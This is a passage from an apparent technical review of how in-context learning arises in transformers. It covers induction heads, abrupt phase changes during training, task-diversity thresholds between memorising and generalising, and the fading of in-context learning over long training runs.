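| Small and large models look alike | Analogy | Not applicable | Suggestive |

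Only the smeared-key and ablation experiments provide causal evidence, and both used small models. For large models, the claim rests on correlation, a few examples and an analogy with small ones.

The examples come from the model with 13 billion weights. In one, Olsson and colleagues gave the model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category. The same head had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on random tokens, so an induction head can do something close to few-shot classification. But the examples cover only three hand-picked heads, so they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this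 way. Yin and Steinhardt's results on function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task, suggest a competing mechanism for few-shot learning.

Ablation also has a weakness, because switching off one head at a time understates the role of induction heads when they duplicate each other. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from two labelled examples, with new random labels in every sequence. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Switching off the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, and switching off any of the others had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the others together could replace it.

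### Why the ability appears suddenly

In-context learning need not grow gradually, even though training changes the weights in small steps, partly because a network can settle on a simpler strategy first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the chains had between two and eight symbols, and the transition probabilities kept changing, so the network couldn't store them in its weights.

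The network went through three stages. Suppose the symbols are A, B and C, and the context is A B A C A B A.

- At first, the network gives every symbol the same probability, here one third.
- Next, it predicts from how often each symbol has occurred in the context (unigram counts). A has occurred four times, B twice and C once, so A gets 4/7, or 57%.
- Finally, it predicts from what has followed the current symbol (bigram counts). The current symbol is A, and A has preceded B twice and C once, so B gets about 67%, C gets 33% and A gets nothing.

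The unigram strategy needs only a head that attends evenly to the whole context. The bigram strategy needs the two-layer circuit, with an induction head that attends to every symbol that came immediately after an earlier occurrence of the current one. With so little data, an ideal predictor would smooth the observed proportions, but the order of the stages doesn't depend on smoothing.

Temporarily relying on a simpler strategy explains why there is a plateau, but not why it ends so quickly. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, attributes the abrupt end to three steps that depend on one another. The network in these experiments has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that turns the final vector into one of 32 labels. It is given eight labeled items and has to label another. During a slow first phase, it learns to guess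 one of the labels in the context, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8. Then the two attention patterns of the induction circuit form at almost the same moment, and accuracy rises sharply.

Reddy reduces the circuit to three numbers. The number β sets how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding token, α sets how strongly the second layer responds to a match, and ξ measures how well the classifier can tell the labels apart. With N pairs in the context, the model works like this:

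- The share of a label's attention that goes to the item before it is p = e^β/(e^β + N).
- The match score is y = α·p.
- The share of the final item's attention that goes to the correct label is e^y/(e^y + 2N).
- The classifier's advantage for the correct label grows with ξ times a quantity that increases with this share.

Because α and p multiply, neither alone does much to raise the correct label's share of the attention. With N = 8, that share is 1/17, or 6%, before training. If only the matching is strong (α = 5, with p still at its starting value of 1/9), the share is 10%. If only the first layer has formed (p = 0.9, α = 0.5), it is 9%. With both in place (α = 5, p = 0.9), it is 85%.

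The same structure determines the order of learning. All three numbers start at zero. While ξ is zero, better attention doesn't lower the loss, because the classifier can't use what it receives. While α is zero, changing β has no effect either. So at first only ξ can improve, and it does so slowly, because the network can only get better at guessing among the labels in the context. Once ξ has grown, α begins to matter, and then β. Each improvement increases the effect of the others, and the loss then drops abruptly.

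Reddy tested this account by removing the slow phase. Every context contained all the possible labels, so guessing among the labels in the context was no better than guessing among all of them. Only two of six runs then learned to use the pairs, and the other four got stuck at a worse solution. So the easy strategy seems to help the network reach the harder one, at least in this design. Reddy notes that some common techniques in language models may make the slow phase unnecessary by aligning the classifier with the labels from the start.

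Reddy inferred the sequence mostly from measurements and simplified models. Singh and colleagues instead intervened during training by clamping parts of the network, that is, making those parts behave from the start as they would in a finished circuit. They could then see how the remaining parts learned on their own.

With nothing clamped, the drop in loss took about 200,000 training steps. Clamping a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference to the shape of the drop. Clamping the whole first-layer step, including the copying of information forward, made the drop sharper, and it took about 75,000 steps. When the matching was clamped as well, the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output, and the loss fell smoothly from the start with no distinct drop. The curve was also fairly smooth when only the matching was left to learn.

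They conclude that the sudden drop comes from three parts that have to develop together: the first-layer step, the matching and the copying. A simplified version of their toy model shows why this causes a delay. Suppose three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and each number starts at 0.01. Training increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)·bc, which starts at about 0.0001. If b and c were already 1, it would start at 0.99, nearly 10,000 times higher. Each number would grow quickly if the other two were already large, but when all three start small, they barely change for a long time.

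The division into parts also explains some effects of the training data. More character classes delayed the phase change by making matching harder, and more labels delayed it by making copying harder. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they didn't test this. Their account seems to agree with Reddy's on the main point, although they present their three parts as different from Reddy's. Reddy's classifier and their copying step both turn the label that the head has found into an answer, a step that earlier work had often treated as easy.

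In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that even a single part of the circuit can appear suddenly. Their network has one attention layer and has to output the previous token at each position, which is the job of the previous-token head. They use Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior that favours small weights. With little data, the most probable pattern spreads attention evenly. As the data increase, a second good solution develops close to the pure previous-token pattern, and it becomes the more probable of the two at about 300 training sequences in their main example. Patterns halfway between are less probable than either, so the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other.

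The jump depends on softmax, which turns matching scores into attention weights. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the theory predicts an early shift to even attention and then a gradual move towards the previous token. Networks that Lavie and colleagues trained in the ordinary way behaved as the theory predicts in both cases. The theory reduces a whole attention matrix to one or two numbers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for this kind of reduction. It proves that, on a class of inductive reasoning tasks, training that starts within a few interpretable dimensions never leaves them.

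Lavie and colleagues infer that nothing measurable gives advance warning of the jump. This may not hold for language model training, because their transition happens as the amount of data grows from one network to the next, rather than as a single network trains for longer, and it concerns only the first layer of the circuit. In Reddy's complete circuit, a slow phase comes before the jump.

### Predicting when induction heads form

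If the onset follows from how training works, it should be possible to predict it. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text each, varying the batch size B (sequences per training step) and the context length C (tokens per sequence). They defined the onset as the point where the best prefix-matching score in the model leaves its initial plateau. After adding six Pythia models, a public series with checkpoints from very early in training, they fitted this formula for the number of training tokens at onset:

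N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

The Pythia models have B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so N ≈ 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 0.82 billion tokens. Each step processes 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 million tokens, which puts the onset at about step 390.

Both exponents are below 1, so larger batches and longer contexts delay the onset in tokens but bring it forward in steps. Doubling the batch size multiplies the tokens needed by 2^0.63 ≈ 1.55 and the steps by about 0.77, so each step makes more progress, but less than twice as much. An earlier onset in steps doesn't always lead to a better model. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, the final loss improved with batch size only up to 64 and then got worse.

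Across 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of r = .986. This figure somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to the same models. Also, tokens at onset equal steps × B × C, so the known quantities B and C are factors in both the predicted and the observed counts. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula still explained between 77% and 93% of the variance with only two inputs.

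Model size made no detectable difference. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues, who saw the phase change at similar points in small and large models. But every model in the fit with more than 350 million weights is a Pythia model, with the same batch size and context length. The data therefore show that size hardly matters within that series, but they do not show whether the exponents for B and C hold in large models.

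The formula also seems to predict poorly outside the range of its data. Olsson and colleagues' small models used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch of roughly 120 sequences. The formula predicts a phase change at less than 0.4 billion tokens for these values, but Olsson and colleagues reported one at 1 to 3 billion. Differences in architecture and the slow rise of the learning rate may account for some of the gap. Long contexts may also delay the change by making the right token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this delay in their longest contexts and suggest that the formula may hold only until this effect dominates.

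### What the training text has to contain

Induction heads can lower the loss only if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues separate this recurrence into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The repeated A is followed by B again and the repeated E by F again, but the repeated B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the repeated F. Two of the four repeats therefore count as reliable, which gives a reliability of 0.5.

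They trained 60 models on artificial text, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. No induction heads formed when either value was too low, but reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. For example, heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because if a token's old successor is right only one time in ten, copying it will usually be a mistake, no matter how often the model has the chance.

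Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and when the tokens also fell into groups with similar successors.

The exact boundary probably doesn't apply to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average reliability in a 64-token context is only about 0.07, well below what the artificial text required, yet induction heads formed at that context length. A few names and set phrases may repeat very reliably despite the low average. The artificial text had the same reliability for every token, so it couldn't reproduce this variation.

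### Whether the jump is an artefact of the metric

Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score it. Suppose the correct token slowly climbs from 50,000th place in a model's ranking to second. Accuracy counts only first place, so it stays at zero throughout, then jumps when the token moves up one more rank, even though the ability grew gradually.

Aoyama and colleagues checked for this by tracking four measures in a model with 125 million weights as it learned to continue repeated random sequences. For individual heads, they measured the prefix-matching score and the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score. For the whole model, they measured accuracy and the correct token's average rank. All four changed abruptly at about the same time. A gradual improvement should have shown up in the average rank, which changes even when the correct token moves up slowly.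 The bump that Olsson and colleagues found in the training loss also suggests an abrupt change, because the loss responds to small improvements in probability too.

So the jump isn't just a product of all-or-nothing scoring, although accuracy was somewhat misleading. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures, and at a batch size of 512, judging by accuracy, the model looked as if it had failed to learn the task, even though the average rank of the correct token had improved sharply.

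The prefix-matching score can mislead as well. Aoyama and colleagues made artificial texts in which tokens followed one another at random, apart from repeats that they inserted with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. Models trained on these texts had low prefix-matching scores, so by that measure they had no induction heads. But they did well on the other measures, including the direct contribution of single heads to the correct answer. Aoyama and colleagues can't yet explain this, but they suggest these heads may complete repeated patterns by a different mechanism.

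## The view that training on many different tasks brings it about

Induction heads form only if the training text repeats itself reliably enough, so even the circuit account depends partly on the data. Other researchers start from the data and consider how much a network has to store. A network that stores its training tasks needs more capacity with every task added, whereas a procedure for learning from examples needs the same capacity for ten tasks as for ten million. When there are few tasks, storing them is the easier way to lower the loss. Once there are enough, learning from examples works better, and the network can then also handle tasks that weren't in its training.

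Kirsch and colleagues measured how many tasks an ordinary network could store when it saw one input at a time and no examples. The number grew roughly in proportion to the network's size. A transformer that first saw labelled examples of the task could fit seemingly any number of tasks, provided it was above a certain size and had trained on enough of them.

### From storing tasks to learning them

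Kirsch and colleagues make their tasks from standard image collections, such as MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes. For each task, they draw a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, and turn every image x with label y into the pair (Ax, ρ(y)). The matrix mixes all the pixels, so the images look like noise to a person, but two sevens usually remain more alike than a seven and a two. Each draw of A and ρ gives a new task, so one collection of digits can supply as many tasks as the experimenter wants.

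They then trained separate transformers on different numbers of digit tasks and compared accuracy at the start and end of a sequence. With few tasks, the network memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on the training tasks (task identification). With the largest numbers of tasks, accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits and on scrambled pictures of clothes. This last result required at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks and a large enough model.

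The learning procedure that the network acquired from digits also worked well on images of clothes. After 99 examples, it classified 62.2% of new images correctly, about as many as a transformer trained on clothes. Ordinary gradient descent, which updated a network's weights after each example, reached 50.8%. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the network trained on digits reached only 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network pre-trained on photographs. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the inputs rather than the learning procedure.

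Diverse tasks weren't enough for every architecture. An LSTM with the same training reached 28.1% on clothes and 25.4% on new digit tasks, where the transformer reached 73.7%. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. An LSTM has to store everything it has read in one vector of fixed size, while a transformer keeps keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the sequence. When they varied memory size, architectures with the same amount of memory performed about equally well, and the number of weights was a much poorer predictor of performance. That fits the argument about cost, since a network that learns from examples needs somewhere to keep what it has learned so far.

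### The plateau before learning begins

In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss plateaued for longer when there were more training tasks. In one run, it barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network picked up small accidental regularities in its training data and got worse on unseen tasks. Some networks were still on the plateau when training ended at 50,000 steps.

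Three changes helped:

- Larger batches shortened the plateau, because averaging over more sequences makes each update less noisy.
- A change to the optimiser more than halved it. Adam, the usual choice, rescales small updates by dividing by their typical size plus a small constant. On the plateau the updates were so tiny that this constant held them back, and lowering it helped.
- Biasing the data removed the plateau altogether. Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed order of the labels for part of each batch. The network first memorised that order and then went on to learn from examples.

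The last result agrees with Reddy's finding that an easy strategy can lead a network to a harder one. It also suggests that, at least early in training, storing answers is more a step toward in-context learning than an alternative to it.

Training on different kinds of task together can shorten the plateau. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which transformers trained on several classes of function together, such as linear and quadratic ones, learned faster than transformers trained on each class alone. The paper reproduces the effect with a GPT-2-style model. This seems to contradict the finding that more tasks mean a longer plateau, but Kirsch and colleagues added more tasks of one kind, which makes memorising harder, while Kim and colleagues mixed different kinds. Their explanation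 is that the plateau is the time a network needs to find what its tasks have in common, and that a mixture makes the common part easier to find.

Kwon and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with a single layer of linear attention. Each task is a vector of coefficients, and they compare tasks drawn from two overlapping groups with tasks drawn from one large group. For example, if each of the two groups uses 8 directions in the space of coefficients and they share 4, together they cover 12. With the total variance fixed at 1, as in the paper, each shared direction has a variance of 1/8 in the mixture and each of the others 1/16, whereas every direction in a single group covering all 12 has 1/12. The network learns the shared directions first because their variance is largest, and the rest follow quickly. The proof covers two groups and a particular choice of small starting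 weights, and the estimate of the training time assumes a certain form for the solution. The result therefore supports Kim and colleagues' explanation but doesn't settle it for full transformers.

### Two ideal predictors

The image experiments show that a network can learn new tasks, but not how close it comes to the best possible performance. Raventós and colleagues chose linear regression because they could calculate the best predictions exactly. A task is a vector w of D = 8 coefficients, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. A sequence contains K = 16 inputs with their answers, which include noise with variance σ² = 0.25. They draw M tasks before training and train only on these. The inputs and the noise are new in every sequence, so M alone sets the task diversity.

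Both ideal predictors compute an estimate ŵ of w from the examples so far and predict ŵ·x for the query x. They differ in which tasks their priors include.

The memorising predictor is the exact form of task identification, which averages the M stored tasks according to how well they fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples. The generalising predictor considers every task that the normal distribution could produce, which leads to ridge regression:

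ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their answers and I is the identity matrix. Before any examples, the first predictor uses the average of the stored tasks and the second uses zero.

The main network had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorising predictor, so it was excellent on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

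This shift is gradual, so the threshold needs a sharper definition. Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks the same and added more sequences for each. With up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the network a better memoriser, but from 2^15 (32,768) tasks on, it moved the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of training steps or the batch size. Even at 2^15 tasks, the basic training run contained about 3,900 sequences per task, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise the tasks.

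The network could handle new tasks to some extent even below the threshold. With 2^10 training tasks, it already did better than the memorising predictor on tasks halfway between two training tasks, though not as well as ridge regression. With 2^15, it matched ridge regression on these halfway tasks too.

### Why this costs training loss

The memorising predictor gives the average answer to be expected from the examples and the M training tasks, and no other predictor has a lower expected squared error on those tasks. For any other predictor f,

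loss of f = loss of the memorising predictor + average of (f − memorising prediction)²,

with both averages taken over sequences from the training tasks. So a network that predicts differently on these sequences has a higher training loss than it could have had.

A network can't entirely avoid this higher training loss by imitating the memorising predictor on training tasks and ridge regression on new ones, because it has to infer from the examples which kind of task it faces. Normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large, so any sequence from a new task could also have come from a training task with very unlucky noise. Such sequences are so improbable on training tasks that treating them as new could still add very little to the loss. But Raventós and colleagues also measured the loss on the training tasks, and it was visibly higher than the memorising predictor's. They call the behaviour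 non-Bayesian because the network departs from the ideal inference for the tasks it trained on.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was only memorising its training tasks imprecisely. They compared it with a blurred memorising predictor, which surrounds each stored task with a cloud of similar ones. The transformer did better, even when they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

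Another possible explanation is that the network hadn't trained for long enough. To check, the researchers took a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and trained it four times as long, for 2 million steps. The threshold didn't change. Above the threshold, the network's learning curve was also very similar to that of a network that received new tasks throughout training.

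Two more results fit the idea that whether a network stores tasks or learns them from context depends on which takes fewer resources. Adding layers to the small network or widening it raised its threshold, as one would expect if a larger network can store more tasks, though widening the larger network made no difference. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

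### Whether the threshold is permanent

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues read these results differently in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They describe a network's prediction as a mix of the two ideal predictors,

p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalising prediction),

and propose a formula for how the weight p changes during training:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K₁^β − K₂^β).

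Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss. K₁ and K₂ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, and fit α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

The first term reflects the lower loss of memorising and grows with training, while the second is a fixed penalty for complexity. The penalty dominates early on, so the network favours the simpler, generalising solution, but the first term can eventually outweigh it. Extra tasks delay the switch to memorising because there is more to store and memorising reduces the loss by less. The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, and the time to reach that point is proportional to (complexity penalty/ΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, for example, doubling that ratio would make the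 switch take four times as long.

On this account, a preference for simple solutions is enough for the network to learn a procedure that works on other tasks, even without any information that those tasks exist. Wurgaft and colleagues object to the label "non-Bayesian" because a learner that weighs simplicity against fit can rationally choose the generalising predictor even though that predictor has a higher training loss.

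The formula fits very well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on linear regression, classification and predicting which balls are drawn from an urn, using 72 combinations of settings with 11 training runs each. For regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. These comparisons only used sequences from the training tasks, though, so they don't show that the formula predicts behaviour on new tasks. The complexity measure also failed in three of the classification settings, where the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. A network can also behave like a mix of two predictors without containing two separate mechanisms.

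The sharpest disagreement is about what happens past the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more training then brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute this, and report that memorisation keeps growing. Their evidence depends on a relative measure:

relative distance = ½[1 + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising)/(distance between the two)].

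The relative distance is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. Suppose the two predictors are 0.5 apart, and a network starts out 0.2 from the generalising one and 0.6 from the memorising one, which gives a relative distance of 0.10. If these distances later fall to 0.1 and 0.45, the relative distance rises to 0.15. The network has become more of a memoriser by this measure, even though it is also closer to ridge regression, the generalising predictor, than before. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern, so both groups' measurements can be correct.

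Their disagreement is about what would happen with unlimited training. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance to ridge regression to eventually start growing again, as it did in their runs with 256 and 512 tasks over 100,000 steps. But both task counts are well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found, even for the small network. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, the switch could also take practically forever when the two predictors make almost the same predictions. The results are a good reason to doubt that the threshold is permanent, but nobody has shown that a network trained on 2^15 or more tasks ends up memorising them.

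### How many tasks per dimension

The threshold rises slowly with the size of the problem. Raventós and colleagues put it at roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, so doubling the number of coefficients about doubles the number of tasks needed. For the memorising predictor to do well on new tasks, the number of training tasks would have to grow exponentially with the number of coefficients, because any new task must be close to one it has stored.

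Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derive the same kind of scaling for a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has one layer of linear attention, reduced to about d² adjustable weights for tasks with d coefficients. They measure how much higher the error is on new tasks than on the k training tasks. With very long contexts and a very large amount of training data, this gap is

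(1 − k/d)·(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if k is less than d, and 0 if k is greater than d.

Here ρ is the noise variance and c compares the amount of training data with the context length. With d = 100, ρ = 0.01 and c = 0.2, the gap is 0.50 for 50 tasks and 0.10 for 90, and it disappears above 100. Intuitively, fewer than d tasks leave some directions in coefficient space unused, so the network isn't trained on them. When contexts and data are limited, the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k once there are many tasks, but it doesn't vanish. Lu and colleagues say that some steps of the derivation aren't rigorous, but their simulations agree with it.

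The theory matches the scaling in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, but not the numbers. Its transition comes at one task per coefficient, and theirs comes at about 2,000. The two studies define the transition differently, which may explain some of the gap. A more important reason is probably that the simplified network can't implement the memorising predictor. It predicts by multiplying a fixed set of weights by simple averages over the examples, so it can't compare the examples with a long list of stored tasks. A full transformer can, so it takes far more tasks before learning works better than memorising. The theory therefore shows how many tasks a network needs to cover the whole space, but gives little indication of how many it takes before a network that can memorise switches to learning.

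### The range of tasks

In all these regression experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on only part of the range of tasks. Each task has 10 coefficients and is a point on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole, and the angle φ between the pole and the edge of the cap sets the cap's size. The cap covers half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at φ = 180°. Each training sequence used a new task from the cap, so there was no fixed list to memorise.

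Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Noise in the answers moved the transition to about 135°. On a task outside the cap, the ideal predictor for the cap could at best choose the closest task inside it. Transformers trained on caps of about 45° or larger did better than that, so here too the broader ability depends on not matching the ideal predictor for the training tasks.

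A 120° cap covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120° in both cases, so the transition angle doesn't seem to depend on the share of the sphere that the training tasks cover. The depth of the network didn't affect the angle either.

To compare the effects of the range and number of tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of different sizes on a sphere. Networks with too few tasks did well only on their training tasks. Many tasks from a small cap let a network handle new tasks from the same cap, but only many tasks from a large cap let it handle the whole sphere. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of diversity by itself, since thousands of similar tasks can leave a network specialised. The largest number of tasks, 2,048, is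 far below the threshold of more than 2^14 (16,384) that Raventós and colleagues found. The two results don't conflict, because Goddard and colleagues only required a low error on new tasks and did not test whether further training would push the network towards memorising its training tasks.

In Kwon and colleagues' linear model, a network can handle a new task if it combines directions from the training tasks, even when no training task combined them in that way. If some training tasks use inputs 1 and 2 and others use inputs 1 and 3, the network can handle a task that uses 2 and 3, but not one that needs input 4. This condition may also be necessary for full transformers, but it can't be sufficient. If it were, Goddard and colleagues' networks would have succeeded at every angle, because even a very small cap contains tasks that together span all ten dimensions.

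Training on a narrow range of tasks also has an advantage, because the network needs fewer examples. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two transformers on quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients. One transformer trained on the whole family and the other only on functions from a hidden two-dimensional part of it. Given four examples of a new function from that part, the broadly trained network had an error of 0.67 and the specialised one 0.08. Ridge regression with all 21 coefficients needed 20 examples to do as well as the specialised network with four. Goddard and colleagues saw the same advantage with short contexts, where networks trained on small caps did better than ordinary least squares on tasks from those caps.

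Shi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, which has two parts. One depends on the number n of examples in the prompt and shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), whatever the dimension of the tasks. The other depends on the number of training sequences, each from its own task, and shrinks as that number to the power −2/(q + 2), where q grows with the dimension of the task family and of the inputs. Halving the second part takes about 11 times as many tasks if q = 5, and about 180 times as many if q = 13. Real networks may need fewer, since this is only an upper bound. But it shows how training on related tasks can reduce the need for a long prompt, provided that the new task belongs to the same family.

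### Whether next-token prediction is enough

Language models don't train on a list of separate tasks, so it's less clear what task diversity means for them. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-context learning follows from the training objective itself. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position, and it is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities for every token given all the preceding text. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, more preceding text never increases the average uncertainty about the next token, and usually reduces it. So a model that minimises its training loss must use its context, and its loss will fall as the text goes on wherever the context is informative.

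The argument applies to any architecture. To test it, Riechers and colleagues trained networks on artificial texts that each mentioned either Mr Dursley or Mr Wonka. The loss curves of both a transformer and a recurrent network, which has no attention heads, showed the bump that Olsson and colleagues associate with induction heads. At least in this small example, the bump seems to come from the data rather than from induction heads.

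Suppose a model trains on sequences of coin flips, and each sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time. On the first flip, the ideal prediction is 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. That flip is strong evidence of which coin is in use, so the expected loss on the second falls to 0.47. With more flips it approaches 0.33, the lowest loss possible for a coin this biased. This is in-context learning in the sense of falling loss, and a model must do it to minimize the training objective.

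However, it doesn't require the model to learn anything new, since the model in this example only identifies which of two stored coins produced the sequence. Given a long sequence from a fair coin, it would usually assign almost all the probability to one of the biased coins, and its loss would be about 1.2 nats, far worse than if it had ignored the context. Riechers and colleagues restrict their claim to sequences like those in the training data, and within that limit it holds. But in the regression experiments, the memorising predictor minimises the training loss, so the argument can't explain why the trained networks learned new tasks instead.

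With many coins of evenly spread bias, the problem would largely disappear, because one of the stored coins would always be close to the new one. Eight coefficients are much harder to cover this way than a single number. Even with 2^15 stored tasks, a network that only identifies stored tasks still does clearly worse than ridge regression on new ones.

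## The view that it is one strategy among several and can disappear

Researchers who study task diversity mostly ask which solution a network arrives at. Others think that memorising answers and using the context develop side by side in one network, and that the training data and the length of training determine which one controls the output. On this view, in-context learning can dominate for a while and later give way to memorisation, even if the data stay the same.

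### Data that both strategies can solve

To see which strategy a network prefers, researchers need a task that either strategy can solve. Chan and colleagues built such a task in 2022 from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence has eight labelled drawings and then a ninth, the query, for the network to label. Each character keeps its label throughout training, so the network can memorise it. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character occurs three times among the eight examples, so the network can copy the label instead. A second character also occurs three times, so the network can't just repeat the most common label. In the remaining sequences the characters are random, and the context rarely helps.

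The more of the sequences were bursty, the more a 12-layer transformer learned in context and the less it learned in its weights. Other changes to the data had the same effect:

- Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and then, by rotating and mirroring the drawings, to 12,800. Each character then comes up less often, but this isn't the whole reason. With 1,600 characters, memorising was slower even for the same number of exposures per character.
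- They gave each character several possible labels and used only one of them within any sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text.
- They used 20 different drawings of each character instead of a single one. This makes the task harder for both strategies, and they were surprised that it strengthened in-context learning. It seems to hurt memorising more.

In all these experiments, a network that was good at one kind of learning was poor at the other. The two coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank x proportional to 1/x^α (a Zipfian distribution). With α = 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common, and the network learned only in context. With α = 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of the data. The network memorised these ten and still used the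 context for characters it had never seen. With α = 3, three characters make up 97% of the data, and the network no longer learned in context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar distribution, with α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ between training set-ups.

The data weren't enough by themselves. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never beat guessing on the in-context test.

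### The rise and the fall

Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning decline in some networks, but only with less bursty data. That decline is easy to explain, because copying from the context fails whenever the query's character isn't in it, so a network has to memorise labels to get those sequences right.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty, which removed this reason. They used a 12-layer model and 1,600 characters, a set-up that had strongly favoured in-context learning, and trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In both runs, in-context learning peaked and then gradually faded while the training loss kept falling.

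The network wasn't memorising whole sequences, since a full run contains only 1.6 billion out of more than 10²⁷ possible sequences. But each drawing appears about 450,000 times in that run, so the network has plenty of opportunity to learn its label.

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
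| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| Zipfian frequencies with α = 1 | Much later | Slow |

None of these changes prevented the decline. Adding layers didn't reliably help, since in-context learning peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one. The number of characters mattered more than the number of drawings per character. With a total of 256,000 drawings, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 each. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with token vectors taken from the LLaMA language models. In-context learning then emerged from only some random starting points, but it always faded, and sooner than with drawings.

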